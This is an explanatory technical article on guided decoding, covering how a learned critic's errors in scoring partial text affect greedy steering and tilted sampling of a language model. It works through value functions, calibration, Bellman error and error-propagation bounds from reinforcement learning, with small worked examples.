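# How errors in a learned critic add up when it steers a language model token by token

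## Text generation as a series of scored choices

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A rule then picks one token and appends it, and the step repeats until a special end token is picked. The simplest rules either take the most probable token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Developers who want different text usually retrain the model, but they can also leave it unchanged and change the rule. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such rules, calls the family that uses an outside score "guided decoding".

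That score often comes from a critic, a second model that rates unfinished text by how well the finished text is likely to turn out. The critic can be much smaller than the model it steers. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) steered a 70-billion-parameter language model with a 1-billion-parameter critic. But a critic learns from examples and will be wrong in places, and the picking rule uses its scores hundreds or thousands of times in one long answer. Whether those errors matter depends on what the critic is supposed to estimate.

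### The tree of possible answers

Call the unmodified language model the base model and write it π_ref. Given a prompt x, it assigns a complete answer y = (y_1, …, y_H) the probability

π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y_1 | x) · π_ref(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π_ref(y_H | x, y_1, …, y_{H−1}).

The horizon H is the number of choices in one answer. Each choice can be a single token or a block of several, so a 1,000-token answer has a horizon of 1,000 if each choice is one token and 32 if each choice is a block of 32 tokens. Real answers vary in length, but much of the theory fixes H to simplify the algebra.

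The prefix is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. In reinforcement learning, the study of how to make sequences of decisions, the prefix is called the state and the next token is called the action. As Zhou and colleagues note, the "environment" in this decision process only appends the token to the prefix, so the result of an action is never random. Two different sequences of actions also cannot produce the same prefix. The possible answers therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root, a complete answer at every leaf, and a fork at every prefix in between. Prefixes that differ only in their last token or block are siblings, and choosing the next token means choosing among siblings. The tree is far too big to search because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an answer of 100 tokens give about 10^470 leaves.

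Each leaf has a final score r(y), and no reward is given before it. The score may record whether a program passes its tests or whether a sum is correct, or it may be another model's rating of the whole answer. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) formally assumes both deterministic transitions and reward only at the end, and observes that plain text generation satisfies these conditions. A model that calls outside tools satisfies them only if each tool's output is a fixed function of what came before.

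The third token of a thousand-token answer may decide its score, but no score exists until the answer is complete. A value function therefore gives every prefix a number that summarises the scores of the complete answers that could follow from it.

### Three numbers for the same prefix

The most direct summary is an average. Let the base model finish the answer from prefix s many times, score each result, and take the mean:

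V_mean(s) = E[ r(y) | s ], with π_ref writing the rest.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value of a prefix this way. Classical planning uses a different summary, the best score that anyone could still reach:

V_max(s) = the highest r(y) among completions of s that the base model could produce.

The remaining one takes more setting up, because it starts from a goal for whole answers. A developer rarely wants the single top-scoring answer. The score is an imperfect stand-in for quality, and text chosen for the score alone can drift a long way from fluent language. The usual compromise is to look for a distribution π over answers that maximises

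E_π[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the base model and β > 0 sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, the target distribution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(y)/β ).

The target distribution π* multiplies each answer's base-model probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) interprets this as Bayes' rule, where the base model is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the likelihood of "success", and π* is what the base model would write given that it succeeds. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) allows any non-negative factor τ(y), called a tilt. If τ is 1 for answers that pass a test and 0 for the rest, the target is the base model restricted to passing answers.

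The value function that belongs to this goal is the expected tilt:

V_tilt(s) = E[ τ(y) | s ], again with π_ref writing the rest.

When τ = exp(r/β), taking the logarithm of V_tilt and multiplying by β puts it back on the scale of the score. The result is the KL-regularised value Q_β(s) = β log E[ exp(r(y)/β) | s ]. Cohen and colleagues show that Q_β approaches V_mean as β grows very large and V_max as β shrinks to zero. In between, it is a kind of optimistic average that gives high-scoring completions more weight than their frequency alone would.

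The notation in the literature makes these values easy to confuse. Mudgal and colleagues write V* for the mean, whereas Rohatgi and colleagues explain in a footnote that V* would normally denote the maximum and that they write V_tilt to avoid the clash. Confusing V_mean with V_tilt does no harm in the common case where the score is pass or fail and the tilt is the score itself, because both then equal the probability that the base model, without steering, goes on to pass. V_max is still different, since it is 1 wherever success remains possible and 0 elsewhere.

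### A tree with two openings

Zhou and colleagues give a small tree in which the choice of value function decides everything. The first token is either Left or Right. After Left, every completion scores 0.1. After Right, the base model writes one excellent completion, scoring 1, with probability 0.05, and otherwise writes something that scores 0. Working out the values gives:

| Opening token | V_mean | V_max | Q_β at β = 1 | Q_β at β = 0.5 | Q_β at β = 0.1 |
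| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

Left has twice the mean of Right, but Right's maximum is ten times as high. Left has the higher regularised value when departures from the base model are heavily penalised, and Right has the higher value once β falls below roughly 0.73.

Both rankings are correct, under different assumptions about how the second token is chosen. If the base model takes over after the first token, Right earns 0.05 on average and Left is the better choice. If steering continues, the second choice can select the excellent completion, and Right earns 1. V_mean scores each token as if steering stopped there, but in practice the picking rule uses the critic again at the next step.

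### How a critic learns its scores

No one can compute these averages exactly for real text, so a critic V̂ has to learn them from samples. Two older methods set the pattern that most later critics follow.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted text with a chosen attribute, such as formality. They took finished texts with a yes-or-no label for the attribute, cut each one at every position, and gave every resulting prefix the label of the whole text. A classifier trained on these pairs predicts whether the text will have the attribute once it is complete, even if nothing in the prefix shows it yet. Bayes' rule then says how to use the prediction:

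P(next token | prefix, attribute) ∝ P(attribute | prefix + next token) · P(next token | prefix).

The last factor comes from the base model and the one before it comes from the classifier. One test shows why predicting the rest of the text matters. The system had to complete a rhyming couplet with a line of exactly ten syllables that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables, it could have written "clear" immediately, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

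The general form of the FUDGE recipe samples complete answers from the base model, scores them, and fits V̂ at every prefix to the final score of the answer, usually by minimising squared error. In reinforcement learning, this is called Monte Carlo training. The conditional average minimises squared error, so V̂ approaches V_mean given enough data and a flexible enough critic. The source of the samples matters because a critic trained on completions from another source would estimate the average score of that source's continuations, not the base model's.

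Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, came in a FUDGE-style version and in another, CD-Q, that uses an identity instead of a finished answer. The mean value of a prefix must equal the average of the mean values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

V_mean(s) = Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · V_mean(s, z).

CD-Q trains the critic to satisfy this equation. The training target is the true score for a finished answer and, for an unfinished one, the critic's own average score over the possible next tokens. Using the critic's own scores as targets is called bootstrapping. It lets the training texts come from any source, though computing the targets still requires the base model's next-token probabilities.

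The two methods produce different errors. Suppose a Monte Carlo critic is trained on 20 sampled completions after Right in the tree above. There is a 36% chance that none of them is the excellent one, in which case the data put the value of Right at zero. A bootstrapped critic avoids this sampling error because it weights the two second tokens by their known probabilities. But if it currently scores the excellent completion at 0.8 instead of 1, it will learn a value of 0.04 for Right instead of 0.05, and the error moves one step up the tree. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between variance and bias. It also describes a standard way to blend the two methods, using a parameter λ that ranges from 0 for pure one-step bootstrapping to 1 for pure Monte Carlo.

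The best amount of bootstrapping seems to depend on the details of the setup. Mudgal and colleagues trained critics to predict the length of a reply and found the Monte Carlo version much noisier than CD-Q, the bootstrapped version. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict the number of tokens remaining and got their best results with no bootstrapping (λ = 1).

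The regression target also determines which value function the critic learns. Fitting r gives V_mean, and fitting exp(r/β) instead gives V_tilt. The rest of the procedure stays the same, but the sampling problem gets worse. At β = 0.1, the excellent completion after Right has a tilt of about 22,000 and the others have a tilt of 1, so a sample that misses the excellent one gives an estimate of 1 for V_tilt, when the true value is about 1,100. Zhou and colleagues train their critic to predict the whole distribution of final scores, from which they can compute Q_β for any β. Learning V_max requires a bootstrapped target that takes the highest score among the next tokens instead of their mean, because fitting sampled scores produces an average.

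### Choosing with the critic

Greedy steering picks the sibling that the critic scores highest. Mudgal and colleagues use a block version, which repeatedly draws K candidate blocks from the base model and keeps the one with the highest critic score at its end. The base model still influences the result because it proposes the candidates. With an exact V_max and every sibling available, greedy steering finds the best answer in the tree, because the value of a prefix always equals the value of its best child. A critic without error can still steer badly if it estimates the wrong quantity. For example, with an exact V_mean, greedy steering opens with Left in the tree above and reaches an answer that scores 0.1.

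Tilted sampling keeps some randomness. It draws the next token with probability proportional to

π_ref(next token | prefix) · V̂(prefix + next token).

Many papers write the second factor as exp(V̂/β). This is the same rule when V̂ estimates Q_β, because exp(Q_β/β) is V_tilt. Scoring the entire vocabulary at every step would be slow, so implementations score only the likeliest tokens. Yang and Klein scored the base model's 200 most probable tokens, and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) scores only the top k.

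If the critic is exactly V_tilt and no candidates are cut, tilted sampling reproduces the target distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues prove it in a few lines, crediting the observation to earlier work including that of Yang and Klein. Write s_h for the prefix after h choices. To turn the products π_ref · V_tilt into probabilities, the rule must divide by their sum over all siblings. That sum is the average of V_tilt one step later, which is V_tilt of the current prefix. So the rule picks y_h with probability

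π_ref(y_h | s_{h−1}) · V_tilt(s_h) / V_tilt(s_{h−1}).

The probability of a whole answer is the product of these token probabilities. The value of each intermediate prefix appears once in the numerator, for the token that completes the prefix, and once in the denominator, for the token that follows it. These values cancel, leaving π_ref(y | x) · τ(y) / V_tilt(x), which is π*(y | x).

The tree example confirms this. Suppose the base model opens with Left or Right equally often and β = 0.1. V_tilt is 2.72 for Left and about 1,102 for Right, so tilted sampling opens with Right 99.75% of the time. After Right, it picks the excellent completion with probability 99.91%, which makes the overall probability of that completion 99.67%. Reweighting the complete answers directly gives the same figure.

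One can sample from π* without a critic by drawing complete answers from the base model and accepting each with probability proportional to its tilt, but this can take too many attempts. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes the letters a, b and c uniformly at random, and the target forbids c. An answer of 100 letters avoids c about once in 4 × 10^17 attempts. With the exact value function, the same accept-or-reject step works letter by letter and needs about 1.5 attempts per letter, or 150 in all. This saving is the main reason to want a critic that can score partial text.

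Exactness depends on using V_tilt. Controlled Decoding samples with exp(V_mean/β), and in the tree at β = 0.1 this rule opens with Left 62% of the time, compared with about one answer in 400 under the target distribution. Zhou and colleagues prove that as β goes to zero, the rule always opens with Left and gets a reward of 0.1, while the target distribution gets 1. Mudgal and colleagues had correctly proved their rule optimal, but for an objective that trades off the mean value of a single token against that token's drift. They note that this is more restrictive than an objective for whole answers.

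Zhang traces the mismatch between the token-by-token rule and the whole-answer target to the rescaling that makes each step's probabilities sum to one. With mean values, the rescaling factors do not cancel along the path, so the rule matches the target only if the accumulated factors happen to be the same for every answer. In the tree they differ, and this cuts the odds of the excellent answer relative to Left by a factor of nearly 700.

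Rohatgi and colleagues point out that computing V_tilt exactly is typically intractable. In practice a learned V̂ takes its place, and the cancellation that made tilted sampling exact is no longer guaranteed. If each of 1,000 choices made some answer 1% too likely, that answer would end up about 21,000 times too likely. The errors might instead largely offset each other, or a later score might reveal an early mistake in time to undo it. The question is which of these happens when the rule uses an approximate V̂ H times, and how the total error grows with H.

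## Which errors in a critic change the next token

Greedy steering and tilted sampling use a critic's score only to compare a prefix with its siblings. A critic can therefore have large errors at every prefix without changing any choice, and even small errors can change many choices. The effect depends on the kind of error, its size, and the picking rule.

### Shared offsets and shared factors

Write V(s) for the true value of prefix s, meaning whichever value function the critic is supposed to estimate. The additive value error is the difference

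Δ(s) = V̂(s) − V(s),

and the multiplicative value error is the ratio

ρ(s) = V̂(s) / V(s).

A critic's mistake can look small as an additive error but large as a ratio. If the true value is 0.90, a score of 0.91 has an additive error of 0.01 and is about 1.01 times the true value. If the true value is 0.001, a score of 0.011 has the same additive error but is 11 times the true value. Values that small are normal on hard prompts, where the base model rarely succeeds.

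Under greedy steering, adding the same offset to every candidate token's score doesn't change which token is chosen, even if the offset differs from one step to the next. Neither does multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor, or any other change that keeps their order. When the errors differ between candidates but none is larger than δ, greedy steering can pick the wrong token only if its true value is within 2δ of the best candidate's, so a single choice loses at most 2δ. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* uses this gap between the values of actions to explain why agents often perform close to optimally while their value estimates are still far off. If the best candidates rarely have nearly equal true values, most errors don't change the choice, and the loss shrinks faster than the error does.

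Tilted sampling depends on ratios. Let π*(z | s) be the probability that the exact rule gives to token z. Substituting V̂ = ρ · V into the rule gives the probability under the learned critic:

π*(z | s) · ρ(s, z) / (average of ρ over the siblings, weighted by π*).

A factor shared by all siblings appears in both the numerator and the average, so it cancels. A shared offset doesn't cancel, and a positive one moves the token probabilities back towards the base model's. Suppose the base model gives two tokens equal probability and their true values are 0.02 and 0.08. The exact rule picks the second token 80% of the time. A critic that doubles both values leaves this at 80%, but a critic that adds 0.1 to both lowers it to 60%.

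Some critics estimate Q_β, the logarithmic form of V_tilt. Adding a constant to all of their scores multiplies every V_tilt value by the same factor, so a shared offset cancels under tilted sampling too. But an offset on only one sibling changes its odds exponentially. At β = 0.1, overrating one sibling by 0.1 multiplies its odds by 2.7, and overrating it by 0.5 multiplies them by about 150.

### Calibration and ranking

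Developers often judge a critic by whether its scores work as probabilities. A critic is calibrated if its scores match the base model's success rates, so that the model goes on to succeed about 70% of the time from prefixes scored at about 0.7. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes two common measures. The expected calibration error sorts prefixes into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each score and the eventual outcome, 0 or 1. It usually stays above zero even for an exact critic, because the outcome of an unfinished answer is uncertain.

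A two-letter version of the earlier task of avoiding the letter c shows that calibration has little to do with steering. After one letter, the true value is 2/3 if that letter was a or b, and 0 if it was c. The table compares the exact critic with three hypothetical ones on one-letter prefixes.

| Critic | Score after a or b | Score after c | Calibration error | Brier score | Greedy steering picks c | Tilted sampling picks c |
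| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | never | never |
| Prompt average | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.25 | 33% (random tie-break) | 33% |
| Inflated | 1 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.23 | never | 4.8% |
| Inflated, with a true zero | 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | never | never |

The prompt-average critic gives every prefix the base model's overall success rate on the prompt, here 4/9. All siblings therefore get the same score, which makes the critic useless for steering. It is still perfectly calibrated at any length, because the true values of the prefixes that the base model writes average to that rate. It would stay calibrated over a mixed set of prompts, and would even separate easy prompts from hard ones. Park and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, a predictor that always returns the average of the whole dataset gets a binned calibration error of zero. The Brier score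 does reveal the problem, since it exceeds the exact critic's score by the variance of the true values.

The inflated critic is badly calibrated but ranks the siblings correctly, so greedy steering with it never writes a c. Tilted sampling writes a c in 4.8% of its choices. On a 100-letter task, if the critic kept scoring clean prefixes at 1 and the others at 0.1, greedy steering would always succeed and tilted sampling would succeed only 0.8% of the time.

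Changing the score for c from 0.1 to its true value of 0 fixes tilted sampling completely, although calibration hardly improves. On the 100-letter task, the true value after a clean first letter is about 4 × 10^−18, so a score of 1 is too high by a factor of more than 10^17. This error doesn't affect sampling because all the clean siblings share the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

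Park and colleagues point out that a monotonic transformation of the true success probabilities preserves their ranking but changes their calibration. They want calibrated scores for a different purpose, to decide how many attempts a question needs. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching at least one success with probability C takes about log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) attempts. When p is 0.1 and C is 95%, that is 29 attempts. If the critic's score is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the system would stop after 5 attempts, which gives only a 41% chance of success.

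In planning, *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (2023) similarly argues that the order in which a heuristic ranks states matters more to a search than precise estimates of the remaining cost, and is easier to learn. Even a heuristic that gives the exact cost does not guarantee that the search examines as few states as possible. This supports training critics to rank when the picking rule is greedy. Tilted sampling also needs the right ratios, and comparing drafts with different openings requires scores that are comparable both within and across forks.

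### From one step to the whole answer

Value error is hard to measure because the true value is unknown. Bellman error needs only the critic and the base model. It measures how far the critic's scores break the one-step averaging identity that CD-Q trains on, which holds for V_tilt as well as V_mean:

B(s) = V̂(s) − Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · V̂(s, z).

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, derive an exact link between the two quantities. In text generation, where the only reward comes at the end and nothing discounts it, the link becomes

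B(s) = Δ(s) − (average of Δ one token later).

A value error shared by a prefix and its continuations cancels out of the Bellman error. If a critic overrates every unfinished answer by 0.2 and scores finished ones correctly, its Bellman error is zero until the last token, where it is 0.2. The value error at a prefix equals the expected sum of the Bellman errors from there to the end of the answer. A Bellman error of +0.0005 per token can therefore add up to a value error of 0.5 over 1,000 tokens, while errors of mixed sign largely cancel.

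Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the Bellman error is a poor guide to the value error. In one of their examples, where future rewards lose 1% of their weight per step, two critics have the same average Bellman error, but one has a value error of 1 and the other 100. When they trained value functions on standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks, minimising the Bellman error directly gave a lower Bellman error than an iterative method did, but a higher value error.

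The multiplicative version compares the same two quantities as a ratio. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, assume that a prefix's score and the average score one token later are always within a factor of 1 + ε of each other. They give conversions between this local error and the value ratio, both of which follow in a few steps if the critic scores finished answers correctly. Starting from a prefix s_h with H − h choices left, apply the local bound once per choice:

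V̂(s_h) ≤ (1 + ε) · E[V̂(s_{h+1})] ≤ … ≤ (1 + ε)^(H−h) · E[V̂(s_H)] = (1 + ε)^(H−h) · V(s_h).

The same argument gives the lower bound, so the value ratio can drift by a factor of up to (1 + ε)^(H−h) in either direction. With 1,000 choices left, cutting ε from 1% to 0.1% lowers the largest possible ratio from about 21,000 to 2.7. To keep the drift bounded as H grows, the local error must shrink in proportion to 1/H.

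For the reverse conversion, suppose every value ratio lies between 1/(1 + ε_V) and 1 + ε_V. Then

V̂(s) ≤ (1 + ε_V) · V(s) = (1 + ε_V) · E[V(s, z)] ≤ (1 + ε_V)² · E[V̂(s, z)],

and the Bellman ratio is at most (1 + ε_V)². Going from global to local costs a square, and going from local to global costs a power of the horizon. A critic that is always within 10% of the true value has a Bellman ratio of at most 1.21. Someone who knew only that figure, and applied the first conversion over 1,000 choices, could guarantee nothing better than a value ratio of about 6 × 10^82.

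Neither bound determines whether the next token changes. The critic V̂(s_h) = (1 + ε)^(H−h) · V(s_h) has a Bellman ratio of exactly 1 + ε at every step and drifts as far as the bound allows. But all siblings have the same number of choices left, so their values are multiplied by the same factor, and both picking rules behave as they would with exact values. A critic from an example by Rohatgi and colleagues overrates a prefix by a small fraction whenever its last letter is "a". If that fraction is 10%, the critic's value ratio never exceeds 1.1, but tilted sampling favours "a" at every fork.

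A critic can also have no Bellman error and still be wrong. A critic is consistent if its scores agree from step to step through to the finished answers. It is then the exact value function for the final scores it assigns, but those scores may reflect the wrong goal. The prompt-average critic is consistent if it also gives every finished answer to a prompt the same average score. Since no answer then scores higher than another, tilted sampling reproduces the base model.

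### Which texts the average should cover

The bounds above hold for every prefix, including ones that no model would write. A learned critic will break such a bound somewhere, so a realistic condition has to limit the average error. This average depends on which texts it covers. A critic usually learns from text written by the base model, but good steering produces text from the target distribution π*, and that text may be rare under the base model.

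Rohatgi and colleagues average over π*. At every position h, they require

E_π*[ V̂(s_h) / V(s_h) ] ≤ 1 + ε_V and E_π*[ V(s_h) / V̂(s_h) ] ≤ 1 + ε_V.

The first average limits overrating and the second limits underrating. Under this condition, a sampler that can delete tokens as well as add them has a proven guarantee. In some constructed examples, more familiar conditions hold almost perfectly and steering still fails.

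Averaging the same ratios over the base model's text seems the natural alternative, since the training data comes from it. In the counterexample, with H = 100, the base model writes 100 random binary digits. An answer has a tilt of zero unless it opens with 50 zeros. Those that do have a tilt of 2^−50, except for one, whose last 50 digits match a secret string and whose tilt is 1 + 2^−50. That answer holds half the probability of the target distribution.

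The critic is exact for the first 50 digits. After that, it gives every prefix with the right opening a score of 2^−50, whatever digits follow. The base model produces the opening so rarely that the ratio averaged over its text is at most 1 + 2^−50. But the scores contain no information about the secret string, so any algorithm that relies on them has to guess, and for at least one choice of string it produces the right answer with probability at most 2^−50. Checking finished answers would help only after about 2^50 attempts. Averaging over π* does show the error, because half the text from π* is the secret answer, whose value the critic underestimates by a factor of about 2^50.

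Standard regression theory provides additive error bounds, which fail for a different reason. Suppose exactly one of the 2^100 strings succeeds, and a critic scores every prefix of up to 50 digits at zero and every longer one exactly. Its additive error never exceeds 2^−50, or about 10^−15, but an algorithm gets no score above zero until it has found more than 50 correct digits by chance. Because the critic scores finished answers correctly, an algorithm with unlimited time would succeed, but the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with H.

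Rohatgi and colleagues attribute this failure to the fact that additive error depends on scale. Halving every tilt and every score halves the additive error but leaves the problem unchanged. They show that an additive bound works if it is proportional to the prompt's value, so that |V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ ε_V · V(x) for every prefix s of a response to prompt x. If the base model solves a prompt 1% of the time, an ε_V of 0.5 allows errors of up to 0.005.

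The fix is to add ε_V · V(x) to every score. No prefix is then underrated, so the average of V/V̂ is at most 1. The other average is of V̂(s)/V(s) over prefixes drawn from π*, which gives each prefix its base-model probability multiplied by V(s)/V(x). The V(s) terms cancel, leaving an additive error averaged over base-model text and divided by V(x), so this average is at most 1 + 2ε_V. A shared offset, which distorts tilted sampling at a single fork, can therefore also protect good prefixes from scores near zero. The method requires an estimate of V(x), and Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether the condition is sufficient without one.

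A small mean squared error on log-values, Q̂ = β log V̂, does not guarantee accurate sampling, even when the error is small under both the base model and the target. In one construction, the base model almost always opens with 1, while the target opens with 0 half the time and then nearly always follows a secret string. After an opening 0, the critic gives every continuation the score that belongs to the secret string. The wrong continuations are rare under both distributions, so their errors barely affect either average, but there are exponentially many of them with the same score as the right one. Any algorithm without access to the true final scores must produce some outputs, which together hold at least a quarter of the target's probability, more than 2^(H−3) times too rarely. An error of 1 in Q̂ is still only 1 when squared, but tilted sampling turns it into a factor of exp(1/β), which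 exceeds exp(H) here because β is smaller than 1/H. Rohatgi and colleagues expect that even the true final scores would not make the task efficient, but they do not prove it.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, found that the two averages over π* combine into a single familiar quantity. Let π*_h be the target's distribution over prefixes of length h, and let π̂_h be the distribution proportional to π_ref(s) · V̂(s). Then

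E_π*[ V̂/V ] · E_π*[ V/V̂ ] = 1 + χ²(π*_h ‖ π̂_h),

where the chi-squared divergence χ² is zero when the distributions match and grows quickly when π̂_h makes likely target text rare. A factor shared by all prefixes of the same length multiplies one average and divides the other, so it drops out. The critic that drifted to a ratio of 21,000 therefore has a divergence of zero. A factor that siblings share but that differs between forks does not drop out, even though it leaves the next token unchanged.

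The divergence measures how closely the scores represent the target distribution, not how often steered answers are correct. On ten problems from the MATH500 benchmark, Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply a trained maths critic's scores separated good prefixes from bad ones. When they steered with a method that keeps several drafts at once, a larger divergence often went with higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also lose some valid ways to solve a problem. That loss is a serious flaw in a sampler meant to reproduce π*, but it may not matter to a user who needs only one correct answer.

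## Errors that enter while the critic is trained

A bootstrapped critic learns to score each prefix from its own score one token later, so a mistake near the end of an answer can spread to every prefix that leads there. Most of the theory of how such errors grow comes from dynamic programming, which predates language models and computes values by working backwards from the end of a decision process.

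### Working backwards from the final scores

If the tree of possible answers were small enough to visit in full, value iteration could compute every value exactly. It starts at the leaves, where the value of a finished answer is its final score, and fills in the rest one level at a time:

V_H(y) = r(y), then V_h(s) = max_z V_{h+1}(s, z) for h = H−1, …, 0.

After H backward steps, every prefix has its exact V_max. Replacing the maximum with the base model's average gives V_mean.

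Real trees are too large for this, so approximate value iteration replaces each backward step with a regression. It samples prefixes of length h, gives each one the highest score that the current critic assigns to any of its children, and fits the next critic to these targets. The fit misses by some amount ε_h(s):

V̂_h(s) = max_z V̂_{h+1}(s, z) + ε_h(s), with |ε_h(s)| ≤ δ at every prefix.

The targets also contain the errors of all the regressions before. If every number in a list changes by at most e, their maximum changes by at most e, so a backward step never enlarges the error that it inherits. It only adds its own. Let e_h be the largest value error at length h. If the critic scores finished answers exactly, then

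e_h ≤ e_{h+1} + δ ≤ … ≤ (H − h)δ.

Averages have the same property, so the bound also holds for V_mean. A regression that overshoots by δ every time reaches the bound. With 1,000 tokens and a δ of 0.001, the error at the prompt can be as large as 1, which is the whole range of a pass-or-fail score.

Errors harm steering only when they differ between branches, because a uniform overshoot raises every sibling's score equally. Suppose the regression overrates prefixes in one style by δ and underrates prefixes in another by δ. Two siblings that begin the two styles can then get scores 2(H − h)δ apart, even if their true values are equal. This is realistic, since a network that misjudges a style at one token will probably misjudge it at the next.

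### Why the classical bound grows with the square of the horizon

The textbook results mostly concern processes that never end. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay, so rewards much more than 1/(1−γ) steps away count for little. This effective horizon plays the part of H. A single value function serves all time steps, and value iteration keeps updating it. If every update has an error of at most δ, then the policy that acts greedily on the result eventually loses at most

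2γδ / (1−γ)²

compared with the best policy.

*Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) gives a short proof that accounts for each factor. Every update multiplies the existing error by γ and adds up to δ, so the value error settles at no more than δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1−γ). Acting on these scores can then lose up to 2γ times the value error at each decision. The 2 arises because the critic may overrate a bad action and underrate a good one, and the γ arises because its scores apply one step in the future. Repeating that loss over the effective horizon contributes the other 1/(1−γ). The bound holds only eventually because the effect of the initial guess takes time to fade.

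At γ = 0.999, a horizon of about 1,000 steps, the bound multiplies δ by almost two million. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1,000 in total, so the bound is uninformative unless δ is below about 0.0005.

Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this bound is tight. In their example, an agent stands on a row of numbered states. At every state but the lowest, it can move down one place without penalty or stay and receive a penalty, so moving is always right. Each update underrates one state by δ and overrates the next by δ, and this pair of errors shifts up the row by one place per update. The errors build up until staying looks exactly as good as moving at one of the states. An agent that breaks the tie by staying remains there forever, and its accumulated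 penalties approach the bound.

This trap can't occur in text, because a prefix never recurs. Scherrer and Lesner also found a way to remove one factor of the horizon. The agent cycles through the policies that training produced, from newest to oldest, instead of using the newest one at every step. If the cycle includes all of them, the agent's loss is at most 2γδ/(1−γ).

A text critic can get the same benefit because the length of a prefix shows which step it belongs to. When greedy steering uses the critic from the backward pass above, each score on the path from the prompt to the finished answer differs from the next by at most δ, so the prompt's score is within Hδ of the final score that greedy steering obtains. The prompt's score is also within Hδ of the best achievable score, so greedy steering loses at most 2Hδ. Using only the value errors and adding up the possible loss at each choice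 gives a bound of about H²δ. For 1,000 tokens and a δ of 0.00001, the two bounds are 0.02 and 10, and the larger one is useless for a score between 0 and 1.

The smaller error bound requires the one-step equations to hold among the scores used for steering. In practice, one network usually scores prefixes of every length, and its training targets may come from an older copy of itself. If training converges, the old and new scores agree and the smaller bound applies. If training stops while the scores are still changing, only the larger bound applies. Munos makes the same point for discounted problems, where convergence replaces the squared horizon with a factor of 2/(1−γ) on the remaining Bellman error.

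Errors also affect the final policy more the later they occur in training, as Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári show in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*. In their bound, an error's weight shrinks by a factor of γ for each update that follows it. At γ = 0.99, an error made 100 updates before the end has 37% of the weight of one made in the last update, and one made 500 updates before the end has less than 1%. Farahmand and colleagues therefore recommend using more samples or more powerful models in the later updates.

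As γ approaches 1, these weights even out. Without discounting, each sweep over the tree moves an error one token closer to the prompt without shrinking it, while exact final scores keep entering at the leaves. An error can therefore matter for up to H sweeps before it disappears. The advice to concentrate effort late in training still holds, but "late" means the last H sweeps, and none of them deserves more effort than the others.

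### From the worst prefix to the average one

The bounds so far require an error of at most δ at every prefix, but regression only keeps the average error small.

Munos replaced the largest error with an average one by comparing the distribution that supplies the training prefixes with the one the policy visits. If steering reaches each prefix at most C times as often as the training distribution does, the average error on steered text is at most C times the average error in training. For root-mean-square error, the factor is √C. Researchers call C a concentrability coefficient.

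The policy changes during training, and nobody knows in advance which prefixes it will visit. Munos therefore takes the worst case over all sequences of policies:

c(m) = the largest value of P(state y after m steps) / μ(y), over all policies and all states y,

where μ is the training distribution. A discounted average of these ratios gives the coefficient in the loss bound.

In some problems the coefficient is small. One of Munos's examples is a chain of N states in which each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The coefficient stays bounded however long the chain is, because no policy can put much probability on a state that is rare in the training data. The coefficient can also be small when moves are deterministic, for example if each state has exactly one predecessor and one successor.

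Text is close to the worst case. Each choice of token leads to exactly one new prefix, so for any prefix, some policy writes it with certainty. The ratio c(m) is therefore one divided by the training probability of the rarest prefix of length m. Because text can branch at every token, there are roughly 10^470 prefixes of 100 tokens. At least one of them must have a training probability of about 10^−470 or less, so c(100) is at least about 10^470. Even if steering could only choose tokens with a base-model probability of at least 10%, the ratio could reach 10^100. Almost every long prefix that a steered model writes will be new to the critic, and the theory doesn't rule out that the critic's errors are concentrated on those prefixes.

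Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, note that their simplest coverage assumption excludes deterministic systems. Their weaker assumption allows such systems and holds in any finite problem, but a finite problem can have 10^470 states.

Farahmand and colleagues weaken the requirement by using the root-mean-square ratio between the two distributions instead of the largest ratio. A region with a very high ratio then has little effect on the bound if it has very little training probability. For a chain of N states in which the policy drifts to one end, the coefficient falls from N to √N, and the factor in the loss bound falls from about N^(1/2) to N^(1/4). With 10^470 equally likely prefixes, the improved factor is still more than 10^117.

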